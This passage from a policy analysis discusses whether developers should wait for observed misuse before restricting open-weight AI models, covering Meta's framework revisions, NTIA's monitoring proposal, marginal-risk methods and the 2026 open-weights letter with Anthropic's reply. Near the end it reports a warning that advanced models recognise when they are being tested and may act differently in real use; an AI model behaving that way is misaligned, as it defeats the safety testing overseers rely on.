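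Meta also promised to publish a preparedness report with each of its most advanced models. The report is supposed to cover risks Meta observed in earlier deployments, including limited trials. Meta says it will update the report after a major incident, or when it moves a model from hosted access to open weights. It made such a move in October 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after offering the model to developers for about two months. During those months Meta could watch what people asked the model to do. It mentioned no misuse in its announcement of the open version.

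The new framework covers only catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI. It would hardly apply to a research prototype like ChatBIT or to a scam that cost one family its savings. Meta says it deals with other serious harms through separate processes, which the framework does not describe.

Meta mentions no observed misuse in its list of changes between the two versions. It added loss of control as a risk, named the officials responsible and set rules for publishing reports. It also replaced the instruction "Do not release" for high-risk models with "Deploy with mitigations", which allows a release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta says in the new framework that it will record a justification when it changes the document, but its April 2026 entry describes the changes without giving reasons. Misuse could therefore have prompted one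 of the changes without being mentioned there.

Meta still lists better monitoring of released models as future research, though the new wording no longer mentions open-source models specifically. Tse and colleagues cite the framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

Among other developers, OpenAI most clearly linked misuse to a release in writing, citing the lack of observed misuse when it released GPT-2 in 2019. In its notice about VibeVoice, Microsoft gave misuse as the reason for withdrawing the model, but not for the redesign that followed. Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not known to have tied a later open-weight release to reported misuse.

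Model cards are not ideal for judging whether developers' monitoring has informed their releases, because they describe a finished model and developers seldom use them to explain why it differs from the previous one.

Regulation may improve developers' records. According to Tse and colleagues, the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act requires developers of open models with "systemic risk" (the potential to cause harm on a very large scale) to track and report serious incidents. However, developers can record only the incidents that someone has connected with their models.

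### Monitoring before restriction

Weak monitoring is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for evidence of harm before restricting open weights. The US government considered waiting after President Biden asked for a report on open weights in October 2023. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA chose to monitor the risks while preparing to act. The other options it considered were restricting the publication of weights and accepting or promoting openness.

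After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government pick indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. Officials could then restrict access to models if the added risk came to substantially outweigh the added benefit.

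NTIA's best argument was that an early ban would prevent the collection of evidence needed to judge whether the ban was right. Researchers learn a lot about open-weight models by examining their internals, which they can't do if nobody publishes the weights. Monitoring would also let the government respond to a specific danger without restricting harmless models.

NTIA acknowledged the main objection, which is that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model, while restrictions work best before any open-weight model has the ability in question. It proposed watching closed models for early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models catching up.

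For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate would put the runway at four to seven months. In that time a government would have to notice the new ability, agree that it was dangerous and put a restriction into force. In 2024 NTIA wrote that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of these risks. Even with more staff, a government would have very little time for those three steps.

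NTIA's critics might overlook one advantage of monitoring closed models, which is that developers who host their models can see actual misuse as well as test results. Real cases could therefore come to light before an open-weight model with the same ability exists. However, closed developers would have to share what they find, and a low number of cases might only mean that their safeguards, which would not protect a downloaded model, were working.

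### How much added harm is enough

Many defenders of open weights ask for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the extra harm that a release makes possible, rather than evidence of misuse alone. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, summarises the method.

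For example, an analyst studying scams in which a criminal copies a daughter's voice and asks her parents for money would first describe the attacker and the method. They would then estimate how much harm such scams do without open models, and how well existing defences, such as calling the daughter back, work. After that, they would look for evidence of the harm a new open model adds and consider how hard it is to defend against. They would also state their assumptions and doubts.

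Suppose voice scams already cost families $10 million a year, and a new open-weight model raises the total to $10.5 million. Its marginal risk is the extra $500,000 a year. If half of all scammers switch to it because it is free, investigators will trace more than $5 million of fraud to it, but most of that fraud would have happened anyway. A developer that heard about the fraud could decide in good faith to publish its next model as before.

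The best reason to ask about marginal risk is that a restriction would burden legitimate users and protect hardly anyone if it only sent scammers back to their old tools. NTIA also adopted this approach so that the government would not treat open-weight models more strictly than other systems with similar risks.

Nobody can observe what scammers would have done without an open model. Victims of a voice-cloning scam will rarely learn which program produced the voice, or which one the caller would have used instead. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to existing work on the misuse of open models, they often found the evidence lacking. That could mean the added harm was small, or that researchers had not measured it properly. If developers may publish until someone proves added harm, they could publish in either case.

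Small increases in risk can also add up across releases, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check the cumulative trend.

Meta's two frameworks suggest another remedy, though Meta does not present it as one. In 2025 Meta considered only catastrophes that nobody could bring about with "existing tools and resources". Another company's dangerous model might have counted as an existing tool, which would have made a similar model from Meta look harmless. The 2026 version specifies a comparison with a world without access to general-purpose AI. With that baseline, a company can't justify a release by pointing to another company's model, as it can under Moonshot's rule of staying behind the best closed models.

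### The 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Reports in July 2026 of a possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models made the dispute much more public. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the industry letter of 24 July defending open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, EleutherAI and Runway.

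The signatories accepted that developers cannot control published weights and that modified copies are difficult to trace. But they asked for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warned against premature restrictions. These positions are in tension because investigators who have trouble tracing modified copies will also have trouble demonstrating the harm, so harmful models could stay unrestricted for a long time.

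The signatories' better argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise responding. People can also misuse closed models or break into the companies that hold them, and closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies hold all the strongest models, one failure could affect many users. On this view, restricting open weights does immediate harm, while the harm it would prevent is uncertain.

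Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. He agreed that open weights helped competition and gave customers more control, and he opposed a ban. But he did not accept that wide access to a dangerous ability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's most worrying example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well.

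Amodei wanted mandatory tests for biological, hacking and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testing before release avoids waiting for victims, which is a problem because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", as he put it. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

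The programmer who blogs as antirez answered that developers already test open models before publishing them, and publish them after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time. He thought leaks from closed laboratories were the greater danger, since one employee with access could copy a few terabytes of weights that the laboratory never meant to publish. He also worried that volunteer maintainers of open-source software would miss security flaws without strong models.

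His point about timing is partly right, and K3.1 Pro fits it. But Moonshot gave the public hosted access to K3 for only 11 days before publishing its weights, so a hosted period can be very short. A leak would be dangerous for much the same reason as an open release, which is a reason to guard closed weights better rather than to publish other models without strict tests.

A stronger objection to relying on tests alone comes from Tse and colleagues, who warn that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently in real use. Testers also have to guess how people will try to misuse a model, so even a rigorous test can miss the misuse that occurs. OpenAI guessed partly wrong with GPT-3.

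Whether it is safe to wait for observed misuse depends mostly on how much damage the early cases would do. Early cases of spam or crude phishing do limited harm, and a developer can learn from them what to change. The first case involving a pandemic virus could kill a very large number of people, and improving the next model would do little to make up for that. Amodei's argument is much stronger for harms of that kind. The letter's approach is more reasonable for common, recoverable harms, provided that somebody is looking for them.

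The two sides may also be using "demonstrated" differently. The signatories did not say whether a harm has to happen in the world or a convincing test is enough. If tests count, their position is fairly close to Anthropic's, and the remaining disagreement is about who should run the tests and what result should stop a release.

A developer can get some evidence of real misuse before releasing a model's weights by first offering the model through its own servers and watching for abuse. Microsoft discovered misuse of VibeVoice in less than two weeks, so even a short hosted period might reveal some misuse. It would reveal less about misuse that depends on fine-tuning the weights, such as offenders' use of altered image models to make abuse imagery.
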